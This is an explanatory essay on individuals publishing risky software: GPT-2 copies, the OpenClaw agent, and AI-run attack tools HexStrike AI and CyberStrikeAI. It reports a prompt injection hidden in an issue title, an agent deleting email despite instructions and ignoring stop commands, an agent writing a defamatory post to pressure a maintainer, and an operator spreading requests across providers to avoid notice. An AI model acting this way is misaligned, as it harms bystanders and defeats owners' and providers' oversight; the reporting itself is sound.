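Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he had a new argument about later models. He wrote that a researcher would someday build something truly dangerous, and that by then the field would need a habit of respecting other people's safety concerns. Researchers are under pressure to publish first, and if they ridicule anyone who delays, they will compete by taking fewer precautions. Leahy therefore thought researchers should respect a request for caution even if the concern behind it later proved mistaken.

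By this time he also knew that his copy was poor. With OpenAI's help, he had compared it with GPT-2 on standard tests of text prediction, where a lower score is better. On one, LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (Leahy, 2019), he judged that it might be less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still held it back, partly because someone might use it to build a better model faster and partly because publishing it would undermine his message.

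A commenter on LessWrong suspected that Leahy was protecting his reputation after an embarrassing failure. Leahy's account suggests otherwise. He said that learning of the failure at first made him *more* willing to publish, because most of the safety worries no longer applied. He agreed that his decision was mostly symbolic. The case shows that a respectful conversation can persuade an independent developer to wait, but not that his waiting prevented any harm.

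### Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen publish

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a working full-size copy. They had never built a language model. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and assembled their own collection of web pages because OpenAI had not released its data. Google again provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

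In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two main reasons for publishing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, and that if two beginners could reproduce it, so could many others. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, so withholding them mainly hurt the defenders.

The first reason is strong, although a malicious group might not have had free use of Google's machines. The second is weaker. Grover's largest model did identify Grover's own output with 92% accuracy, but when OpenAI compared models of equal size, RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 did. Researchers could also train a detector on the sample texts OpenAI had published in May, without having the model. They did need the model's weights to study what happened when somebody trained it further for a new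 purpose, and before August only OpenAI's partners could do that with the two largest versions.

Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success. Leahy's threat to publish, by contrast, had got him a conversation within days. Leahy's restraint could not keep a full-size model from the public for long, because other people were free to release one.

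People were still downloading Gokaslan and Cohen's dataset, OpenWebText, close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

### What the delay achieved

OpenAI withheld its full model for almost nine months, but a comparable copy was public after about six. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay was probably most effective against people with some programming skill but no access to large computers. Solaiman and colleagues thought that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skills and resources.

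Researchers used the delay to do useful work, including the studies of credibility and extremist propaganda. The delay did less for practical defence. OpenAI published its best detector on the same day as the full model, so websites could not install it beforehand. OpenAI also hoped the public would use the time to become more sceptical of what it read, but offered no measurement of whether this happened.

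Critics could cite the lack of observed serious misuse as evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, while defenders could cite it as evidence that the precaution worked. The evidence does not settle the matter, because for most of the period OpenAI was watching how people used the smaller models, and it could not see what well-resourced groups did in private. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The public interest in misuse is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI's warning had created some of it.

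On balance, the evidence favours the critics, at least for GPT-2 itself. Anyone could download a full-size model after Gokaslan and Cohen's release, yet by November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also concluded that producing convincing messages in bulk, without a person checking them, remained difficult. This suggests that GPT-2 did little visible harm mainly because it was not yet good enough. However, about ten weeks is a short time to look for harm, and the finding is weak evidence about better models.

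### Publicity, exclusion or practice

Many academics suspected from the start that OpenAI wanted attention. The technology publisher Packt collected some of their reactions from Twitter. Mark Riedl accepted that GPT-2 was good work but argued that withholding it exaggerated its importance and prevented others from replicating it. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticised how it handled the announcement and warned that hinting at dangers without evidence was risky.

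OpenAI got publicity from the delay, but that doesn't prove publicity was the motive. Nearly a year earlier, the company had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also later released the whole model and its findings instead of keeping the model as a product. A company can enjoy the attention and still be right to delay, so it is more useful to ask what other people lost because of the delay.

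Hugh Zhang, then a researcher at Stanford, made the fullest case that withholding GPT-2 did too much harm, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Zhang concluded that society should publicise deceptive technologies instead of suppressing them. He also argued that researchers need each other's models to check results and build on them. If OpenAI still wanted to wait, he thought it should commit to a release date.

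A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected to the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also works better for a single faked picture than for spam, which can do damage by its quantity even if most readers aren't fooled. But his proposal of a fixed date was sensible, because defenders would have had time to prepare and outside researchers would have known how long they had to wait.

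The charge of exclusion is partly fair. Researchers outside the four partner institutions had to do without the largest models or rebuild them, which took either $50,000 or free computing from Google. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the problem and wrote that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power. But the exclusion was temporary and partial, since OpenAI released a larger model every few months.

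The best defence of the delay is that it was practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that if AI researchers one day have to handle a truly dangerous system, they will need many past examples to learn from, and somebody has to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. However, if a company warns about a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, people may take its next warning less seriously.

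In 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision and compared predicting AI risks to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). By that year, a programmer with a rented server could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024).

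### The search for publication norms

GPT-2 started a wider discussion of how AI researchers should publish risky work. Much of it took place through the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations that included OpenAI. The Partnership and OpenAI held a joint discussion in March 2019 and began a project on responsible publication in June. They considered staged release and having laboratories review the risks of their own research before publishing it.

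The project had not published its conclusions by November, but some members were already trying out its ideas. Salesforce drew on them when it decided to publish CTRL, a language model that gave users more control over the output, together with an analysis of its effects on society. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a steering committee from the Partnership to help design a deepfake detection competition. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that the field develop better methods for weighing risks against benefits, make it easier to share unreleased models with outside researchers, and improve communication between laboratories.

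Several builders followed OpenAI's example in 2019. The team behind Grover at first withheld its larger versions and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face released a chatbot but not the larger model behind it, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator about as large as the GPT-2 models then available. These decisions were voluntary, and between August and November some other organisations released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still went ahead with its remaining stage, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

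The norms were also hard to follow because builders knew little about each other's plans, and how much a delay achieves depends on what others are about to publish. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would soon release similar models. Afterwards, it mostly could not find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had progressed.

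## OpenClaw: one developer releases an agent to everyone

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Peter Steinberger, a lone programmer in Vienna, published OpenClaw in November 2025 without stages, while he was still writing it. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had no grand plan. OpenClaw could do much more than GPT-2, which only generated text. It could read its owner's email, run commands on the owner's computer and start work while the owner was asleep.

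### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own computer and talk to through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to a hosted model, such as Claude or GPT, or to an open-weight model on their own machine. Its central part, the gateway, runs all the time and passes messages between the app, the model and the computer.

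Suppose a user on a train asks the agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week:

1. The messaging app delivers the request to the gateway on the user's computer at home.
2. The gateway adds standing instructions, notes about the user and a list of the tools the agent may use, and sends everything to the model.
3. The model replies with an action, for example a search of the user's email for the dentist's address.
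4. OpenClaw runs the search through the user's own account and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the model judges that the task is finished.
5. The gateway sends the model's final message to the user's phone.

The agent keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists one file about the user, one about the agent's identity and one called SOUL.md, which holds the rules for its behaviour. The user and the agent can both edit these files, so the agent's rules can change without the user noticing. Steinberger gave the agent access to OpenClaw's source code, so users who dislike a feature can ask the agent to rewrite it.

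The agent can also start without anyone sending it a message. The gateway's scheduler can run a job once, at fixed intervals or at set times, according to the online guide Agentic AI. Another file, HEARTBEAT.md, tells the agent when and how to connect to different applications. Each time the agent starts this way, the model receives a prompt and may act on it.

Users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills, which are instructions or code for a particular task. All Things Open explains that users can write a skill themselves, ask the agent to write one, or download one from ClawHub, the project's public collection.

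OpenClaw is most useful, and most dangerous, when it has access to everything. Krebs on Security (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta". If an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a stranger can trick it into sending them that data. An OpenClaw agent that manages its owner's inbox meets all three conditions.

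### From a one-hour prototype to a foundation

Steinberger spent 13 years building a company around software for displaying PDF files, sold it, and then lost interest in programming for about three years. He had wanted a personal AI assistant since April 2025 but assumed that the big AI laboratories would build one. In November he was annoyed that it still didn't exist, so he spent an hour connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) dates the first entry in OpenClaw's code history to 25 November.

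The project took off around New Year, after Steinberger let strangers talk to his own agent in a public chat room on Discord. One night he shut the program down and went to bed, but it restarted by itself, and he woke to more than 800 messages from people who had been talking to it. Summify's *What Happens When 4.7 Million People Let It Cook*, an automated summary of a later talk, records that he panicked and then found nothing had gone wrong.

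By late January the program was called Clawdbot, and Anthropic asked Steinberger to change the name because it sounded like Claude. He renamed it Moltbot and then, on 30 January, OpenClaw. During the first change, people promoting cryptocurrencies seized his old account names within seconds and used them to spread malware. Steinberger had barely slept and came close to deleting the project, but he kept it because other people had already put work into it and had plans for it.

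By mid-February OpenClaw had about 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its success had caught the attention of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Fortune's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

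Volunteers still did most of the maintenance, and *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes them trying to keep up with the work. By the summer the OpenClaw Foundation was a registered American non-profit with ten full-time staff. It promises to keep the program free and open, but it is not fully independent. Steinberger still makes the decisions about OpenClaw while leading a team at OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors.

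According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), on 26 August the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, which are copies that other programmers can change. Weekly downloads peaked at 4.7 million, which is not a count of users because one person may download many updates. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), NVIDIA and Microsoft have both built products on OpenClaw, and the foundation was courting large companies by the project's first anniversary in November.

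### Moltbook, a website for agents

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans may only read. He had told an OpenClaw agent to build it and wrote none of the code himself. IBM quotes one of its engineers calling the site "a Black Mirror version of Reddit". According to Krebs on Security, Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents and over 100,000 messages in less than a week. Most of the agents cannot have posted anything, since there was roughly one message for every fifteen of them.

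Screenshots of agents on Moltbook apparently plotting against humans spread widely. Some people wrote to Steinberger in capital letters, begging him to shut the site down. He told Fridman he considered the site art, "the finest slop", and both men suspected that people had told their agents to write the most alarming posts. Steinberger granted that his technology had made Moltbook much easier to build, but said that anyone could have built it and filled it with posts from Claude Code.

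Steinberger also admitted that the site was completely insecure, but thought this hardly mattered because nothing on it was private. Fridman objected that agents could leak the keys to their owners' paid accounts. Steinberger's argument holds for an agent that knows nothing about its owner, but OpenClaw agents typically know a great deal about theirs.

### Why Steinberger released it and kept it available

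Besides comparing OpenClaw to a hammer, Steinberger has defended it on more specific grounds, including that he warned beginners. When people in the project's chat room asked what a terminal was (the window in which programmers type commands), he told them that if they had to ask, they shouldn't use OpenClaw yet. They installed it anyway, and he concluded that "the cat's out of the bag" and made security his next priority.

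The warning was sensible, but it reached only the people who asked. Steinberger had also deliberately made the program fun and weird, which he believes is why it beat its more serious competitors. A program designed to be fun will attract beginners even if its author warns people in the chat room.

He also described OpenClaw as existing parts put together in a new way, and he had expected the laboratories to make something similar. This suggests that holding it back would only have delayed such agents until somebody else released one. He may be right, but many companies had worked on agents throughout 2025 without producing one that spread as OpenClaw did. His release probably brought widespread use forward, though nobody can tell by how long.

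Steinberger's best argument is that OpenClaw was not much different from the coding agents that already existed, provided that only its owner could talk to it and it stayed on a private network. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex normally require approval before they run a command, but programmers can turn this off, and Steinberger said that all the engineers he knew did so.

This is an argument from marginal risk, and it works well for a programmer who follows his advice. It works less well for the people he told to wait, who would probably never have opened Claude Code and turned off its permission prompts. OpenClaw also reads messages from outside and keeps running when its owner is away, so a stranger's email may reach the agent when nobody is watching.

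Steinberger didn't need anyone else to approve his decisions, and he released every new version himself until the spring of 2026. Anthropic's lawyers grew uneasy in January, but their concern was the project's name.

According to Video Highlight, Chris Anderson challenged Steinberger at TED over spreading such technology so quickly without extensive safety measures. Steinberger described his work as a glimpse of what is coming and said many users care about safety. He also joked about his own Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to show how a user's choice of hardware can reduce the risk. Running the agent on a separate computer protects the files on the owner's main one, but not an email account the agent can log into or the people it writes to.

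### Flaws in the program

In late January, researchers at the security firm DepthFirst discovered that a malicious website could steal the digital key to a visitor's OpenClaw agent and take full control of it. The news outlet SecurityWeek made the flaw public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The attack could work even if the user had set up the agent correctly.

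Many more reports followed. GitHub recorded 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. Steinberger emphasised in a post on the OpenClaw blog on 30 April that many were worthless. The maintainers had closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that alleged a critical flaw. Some described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature.

However, the maintainers had published 535 of the reports, almost five a day, and 14 of those were critical. The flaws they fixed included mistakes in checking who a user was and ways to escape the sandbox. One flaw on a list kept by GitLab could affect bystanders, because OpenClaw could mistakenly shut down other programs on a shared computer during cleanup. These figures don't measure how many users were attacked through the flaws.

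### Installations open to the internet

Owners control OpenClaw through a web page, which some of them made reachable from the public internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, found hundreds of these exposed installations in a quick search. In a Twitter/X post quoted by Krebs on Security, he warned that an intruder could read months of private messages, take the stored passwords and keys, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change what the owner saw.

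SecurityScorecard later counted far more exposed installations, 40,214 in 76 countries, and judged 63% of those it observed to be vulnerable, according to HackerNoobTips' *Is OpenClaw Really a Dumpster Fire?*. As with the flaws, the count covers installations that an intruder could have reached, and most of them may never have been broken into.

Steinberger regards this as user error. He told Fridman that he had been "screaming in the docs" for people not to put the page online, and that researchers reported it as a flaw only because his settings allowed it. HackerNoobTips, an anonymous blog, says OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. If so, the fault was mainly Steinberger's. He knows the program better than the blog's writer does, but whoever is right, thousands of people ended up with a dangerous setting despite his written warning.

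Using OpenClaw safely required more precautions than most people would take. According to the security company Penligent, Microsoft advised treating it as untrusted code and trying it only on a fully isolated machine. James Wilson, an editor at the security programme *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that he would not use such agents without isolation, but that many people simply start them on their laptops.

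### Malicious add-ons and unwanted copies

Criminals also exploited OpenClaw's popularity. O'Reilly had shown in an experiment how easily an attacker could reach users through a skill on ClawHub. Koi Security then audited the collection and found a malware campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Victims of such a campaign install what looks like a helpful add-on and have little chance of noticing that it is malicious.

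Another attack reached people who had never chosen to install OpenClaw. A Claude-based program sorted problem reports from users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. On 28 January an attacker submitted a report whose title contained a hidden instruction to install a package. The attacker exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. It installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on thousands of computers. Better instructions for OpenClaw's users could not have helped these people, because they did not know they had it.

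### Actions that nobody requested

In late February, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. The commands to stop that she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

Yue is an expert and had given a sensible instruction, so calling this simply a user's mistake would be unfair. A model may fail to follow an instruction in a chat, but a program can block every deletion until the owner presses a button, whatever the model outputs.

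The best-known case hurt someone who was not an OpenClaw user. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

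Willison recounts that the agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), published on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. He had let it run on a schedule with very little supervision. Its rules file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and he said he did not know when some of the file's lines had appeared or changed. He had connected the agent to Moltbook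 early on and assumed its rules had changed there.

A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News thought this sounded like an excuse invented afterwards. The doubt is reasonable, because the owner is anonymous and only he knows what he told the agent. If he ordered the post, the case was ordinary harassment with a new tool. If he didn't, he still left an agent with combative rules to deal with strangers unsupervised.

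Shambaugh also lost much of his privacy because he chose to tell the story of the attack publicly. Some of the press coverage then included quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

The owner had taken the precaution that experts recommend most by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the agent from damaging his files but did not protect Shambaugh. The owner also switched between models from different companies, so no single provider handled all of the agent's requests, which would have made it harder for any of them to notice what the agent was doing.

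### The safeguards that came later

Steinberger and his helpers added most of OpenClaw's protections after it became popular. Each protection was in place by the date given below, but may have been added earlier.

| Safeguard | In place by | Could it have come before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to keep the control page on a private network | February 2026 | Yes, and as a fixed default |
| Sandbox and lists of what the agent may accept | February 2026, but still something to switch on in April | Yes, in a simple form |
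| Stronger encryption and fixes for access to files | Early February 2026 | Mostly |
| Command that audits an installation's security | February 2026 | Yes, for the obvious mistakes |
| Automatic scanning of skills on ClawHub | February 2026 | Yes, if ClawHub had opened later |
| Paid security help | One person by February 2026, a full-time team by summer | Only with money or partners |
| Optional control over each action, through Codex | 30 April 2026 | Yes, in a simple form |

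The audit command looks for common mistakes, such as a settings file that other users of the computer can read, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*. Steinberger also arranged for VirusTotal, a Google-owned malware-checking service, to scan the skills. He expected it to catch a lot but not everything. It also wrongly marked harmless skills as suspicious, and in the month before 30 April the team dealt with about 460 appeals from their authors.

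Steinberger's first hire was a security researcher who had criticised OpenClaw and also sent a fix. As the project grew, NVIDIA contributed engineers, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided a tool that searches the code for flaws. Steinberger argues that open software becomes safe this way, because everyone can see the problems and help fix them.

He has a good case about the code, since outsiders found many of the flaws and some fixed them. But users bore the risk in the meantime. Openness also led to the flood of bad reports, which took up months of his time. According to Summify, he stopped answering friends and no longer used his own program.

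The sandbox matters most for beginners, but it is the safeguard they are least likely to have. In February 2026 the paper *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and made them fail badly. Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox. He wrote that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and that groups should turn sandboxing on.

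His complaint about the guardrails is fair. But if the sandbox is off by default, many groups will not turn it on. And even an agent with a single trusted owner reads emails and websites written by people its owner does not know.

Steinberger has reasons not to restrict everything. Some of the new restrictions removed features that ordinary users liked, in order to stop attacks that most of them would never face. According to GitHub, users complained when the maintainers limited which files the agent could reach, but looser limits risked security incidents.

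### What could have come first, and what a delay would have cost

Several of these protections could have been added before OpenClaw became famous. Limiting the control page to the owner's computer takes a single setting, and ordinary software often asks before deleting something. Steinberger had no sandbox when he put his agent on Discord around New Year, but he had one by mid-February, and he also renamed the project twice in those weeks. Koetsier's *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer* describes how another developer, Gavriel Cohen, soon built a smaller agent designed around isolation. Cohen had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong with OpenClaw, but isolating a risky program was not a new idea.

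Other protections would have been hard to arrange in advance. Few researchers would have examined an unknown hobby project without pay, and no large company would have lent it staff. Longer private testing by a few friends would probably have missed many of the 535 flaws.

A delay in December 2025 would have disappointed few people, because hardly anyone had heard of OpenClaw. Steinberger could have used that month to add a sandbox and safe settings before showing the agent to strangers. He didn't know it was about to become popular, which makes the omission easier to understand. By the end of January he knew, but a pause then would have disappointed many more people and worked less well, because anyone could copy the code and carry on without him.

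OpenClaw's users were getting real benefits. One developer's agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while he slept. Other users automated their grocery shopping or started tutoring businesses. Federico Viticci, who edits the technology site MacStories, called running OpenClaw his "most fun and productive" experience with AI in a while, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Some people who had never programmed contributed to an open-source project for the first time. These are anecdotes, mostly from enthusiasts, and nobody has measured how much time or money OpenClaw saves a typical user.

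Programmers would have lost least from a delay, since they could already use Claude Code or Codex. People without technical skills would have lost more, because OpenClaw let them do things that had previously required a programmer. But they were also the most likely to leave a dangerous setting unchanged, so most of them would have been better off waiting a few weeks for safer defaults.

It would probably not have helped Shambaugh. The owner of MJ Rathbun wanted an agent that worked without him, and he had already isolated it. OpenClaw could have required the owner's approval before an agent published anything or changed its own rules, which might have stopped the post. But he could have switched that off too, and he had good reason to, because he was running an experiment in autonomy.

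## Security testing tools: what happens when individuals publish software that can attack

Steinberger built OpenClaw to run errands, and most of the harm came from accidents, intruders and unsafe settings. Other individuals publish software that is meant to find weaknesses in computer systems or break into them. Many of its users are defenders, such as the penetration testers companies hire to attack their networks with permission, so that weaknesses can be repaired before criminals find them. Criminals need much the same tools, and a published program works equally well for someone without permission.

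### SATAN and Metasploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. This free program checked the machines on a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them, but it did not break in. Newspapers quoted people who compared its release to mailing automatic rifles to strangers, and Farmer parted ways with his employer, the computer maker Silicon Graphics, over the release.

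Farmer and Venema had already argued in a 1993 essay, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, that administrators should examine their own systems as an intruder would, because intruders knew the weaknesses and many administrators did not. CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to computer attacks, also gave defenders some warning by publishing an advisory about SATAN two days before its release.

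The predicted wave of break-ins did not visibly follow, though nobody was counting them systematically. There was no obvious wave of repairs either. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, and judged that intruders could break into or disable more than 60% of them.

H. D. Moore went further in 2003 with Metasploit, which came with working exploits (code that uses a particular flaw to break into a system) and a common way to run them. Moore wanted to give testers and researchers reliable information that was hard to find in public. A tester can also use a working exploit to prove to a doubtful manager that a flaw is real, and to check that a repair has worked. Critics objected that beginners could now do what had previously taken an expert.

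The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept a free version, which is now a standard tool for security testers. Criminals also use it. Its acceptance among testers shows that it is useful to them, but doesn't reflect the views of the people whose systems criminals attacked with it.

### Does published exploit code increase attacks?

People tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers would have chosen anyway, so comparing the number of attacks on flaws with and without public exploit code is not a fair test of whether publishing the code leads to more attacks. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) matched a public catalogue of software flaws against collections of exploits. About 4.1% of the flaws had public exploit code within a year, and the share was much higher for some vendors' products and some types of flaw.

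Public exploit code can appear to make attacks more likely even when it has no effect. Suppose there are 100 flaws in popular software and 900 in obscure software. Attackers use 40% of the popular flaws and 2% of the obscure ones, whether or not exploit code is public. Researchers publish exploits for 50 flaws in each group. Attackers then use 21 of the 100 flaws with public code (20 popular and 1 obscure) and 37 of the 900 without it (20 popular and 17 obscure). The rates are 21% and about 4%, so flaws with public code are about five times as likely to be attacked.

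Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) avoided this problem in *Before We Knew It* by comparing attacks on each flaw before and after its disclosure. They used records from 11 million Windows computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Exploit code may not account for the whole increase, because disclosure also gives attackers other information. The result also may not apply to flaws that no criminal has found, since all 18 were already under attack.

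Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws disclosed immediately to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. They measured attacks using alerts from a security company's clients. Immediate public disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the clients, but did not change the total volume of attacks. They could not randomly assign flaws to the two groups, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

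Keeping exploit code secret also achieves less once a patch (a corrected version of the software) is out, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) monitored decoy computers and found that attacks spiked after vendors patched flaws that had been secret until then.

The evidence that publicity speeds up repairs is stronger for vendors than for their customers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Customers still have to install the patch. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed a group of web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two weeks later, more than two thirds were still vulnerable. A second wave of administrators installed the patch only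 after a worm (a self-spreading program) began exploiting the flaw.

Rescorla's result gives some support to people who publish exploits to make a danger clear, although a worm frightens administrators much more than a demonstration does. These studies favour waiting for a patch before publishing details. They are less useful for judging a tool that can attack many flaws at once, and all their data predates AI models that can write exploits.

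### HexStrike AI: from forum posts to real targets

HexStrike AI lets a model such as Claude or GPT choose from more than 150 existing security programs and run them. A developer published it in 2025 under the name 0x4m4. According to the project's description, as recorded by the software index Ecosyste.ms, it is for penetration testing, security research and hunting for "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. By January 2026 the project had 6,161 stars and 1,390 forks on GitHub.

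Most of those 150 programs were already available. HexStrike mainly adds a model that operates them, a job that used to require a skilled person. By the test of marginal risk, this addition matters more than the number of programs.

Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) warned that within hours of HexStrike's release, people on the dark web were trying to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler devices, which companies use to manage network traffic. According to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, a Check Point director posted screenshots of alleged attackers discussing the tool.

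Those screenshots are evidence of interest, but people on criminal forums often boast, and a post about a break-in does not prove that it happened or that HexStrike made it possible. Later accounts were more definite. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities*, which relied on Check Point, reported that criminals had already begun using the tool in the hope of exploiting flaws faster. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, relied on press articles and recorded that exploitation was already occurring. These accounts repeat one company's warning, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

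Better evidence came from Google, which could see how some attackers used its own model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that APT31, a hacking group based in China, posed as a security researcher and asked Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. In one case the group was trying out HexStrike. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the activity.

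The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that a suspected China-linked group had deployed HexStrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google described an automated search for weaknesses but did not report a successful break-in. HexStrike's use against real targets is therefore well documented, but there is little documentation of the damage it has done.

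### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate break-ins

CyberStrikeAI has a similar design and combines more than 100 security tools with an AI model. A developer called Ed1s0nZ added the first code to GitHub on 8 November 2025. According to the project's page, people were to use it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test.

The tool became widely known because of a criminal campaign that Amazon's security staff uncovered. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices protect the connection between a company's network and the internet. The attacker got in through control pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and did not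 exploit flaws in the devices' software.

Amazon learned so much because the attacker left plans, programs and victims' data on a server that anyone could reach. These files showed that the attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write code. Amazon judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. The attacker copied complete password databases at several organisations, but failed repeatedly against well-protected systems and moved on to easier ones. The attacker's notes included plans to use Meterpreter, part of Metasploit.

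The security company Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to Amazon's report, which does not mention the tool, by looking up an internet address from the report in its own scanning data. According to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a service at that address identified itself as CyberStrikeAI, and traffic had passed between the address and a FortiGate device.

This is good evidence that the attacker's server was running CyberStrikeAI, but it does not show which of the 600 break-ins the tool helped with, if any. Team Cymru last saw it there on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended. The Hacker News (2026) went beyond this evidence when it reported that the attacker had used the tool "to execute the attacks". Even if that report is correct, withholding CyberStrikeAI would probably not have prevented the campaign, because the attacker also had commercial AI services,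 other free tools and custom programs.

Team Cymru also assessed that Ed1s0nZ had some ties to the Chinese government. The developer had submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a Chinese security company that reportedly works for the state, and had listed an award from China's national vulnerability database, then deleted the mention. These facts may justify suspicion, but an independent researcher could also want publicity and an award. They are weak evidence of state involvement in the FortiGate campaign, whose author was apparently after money.

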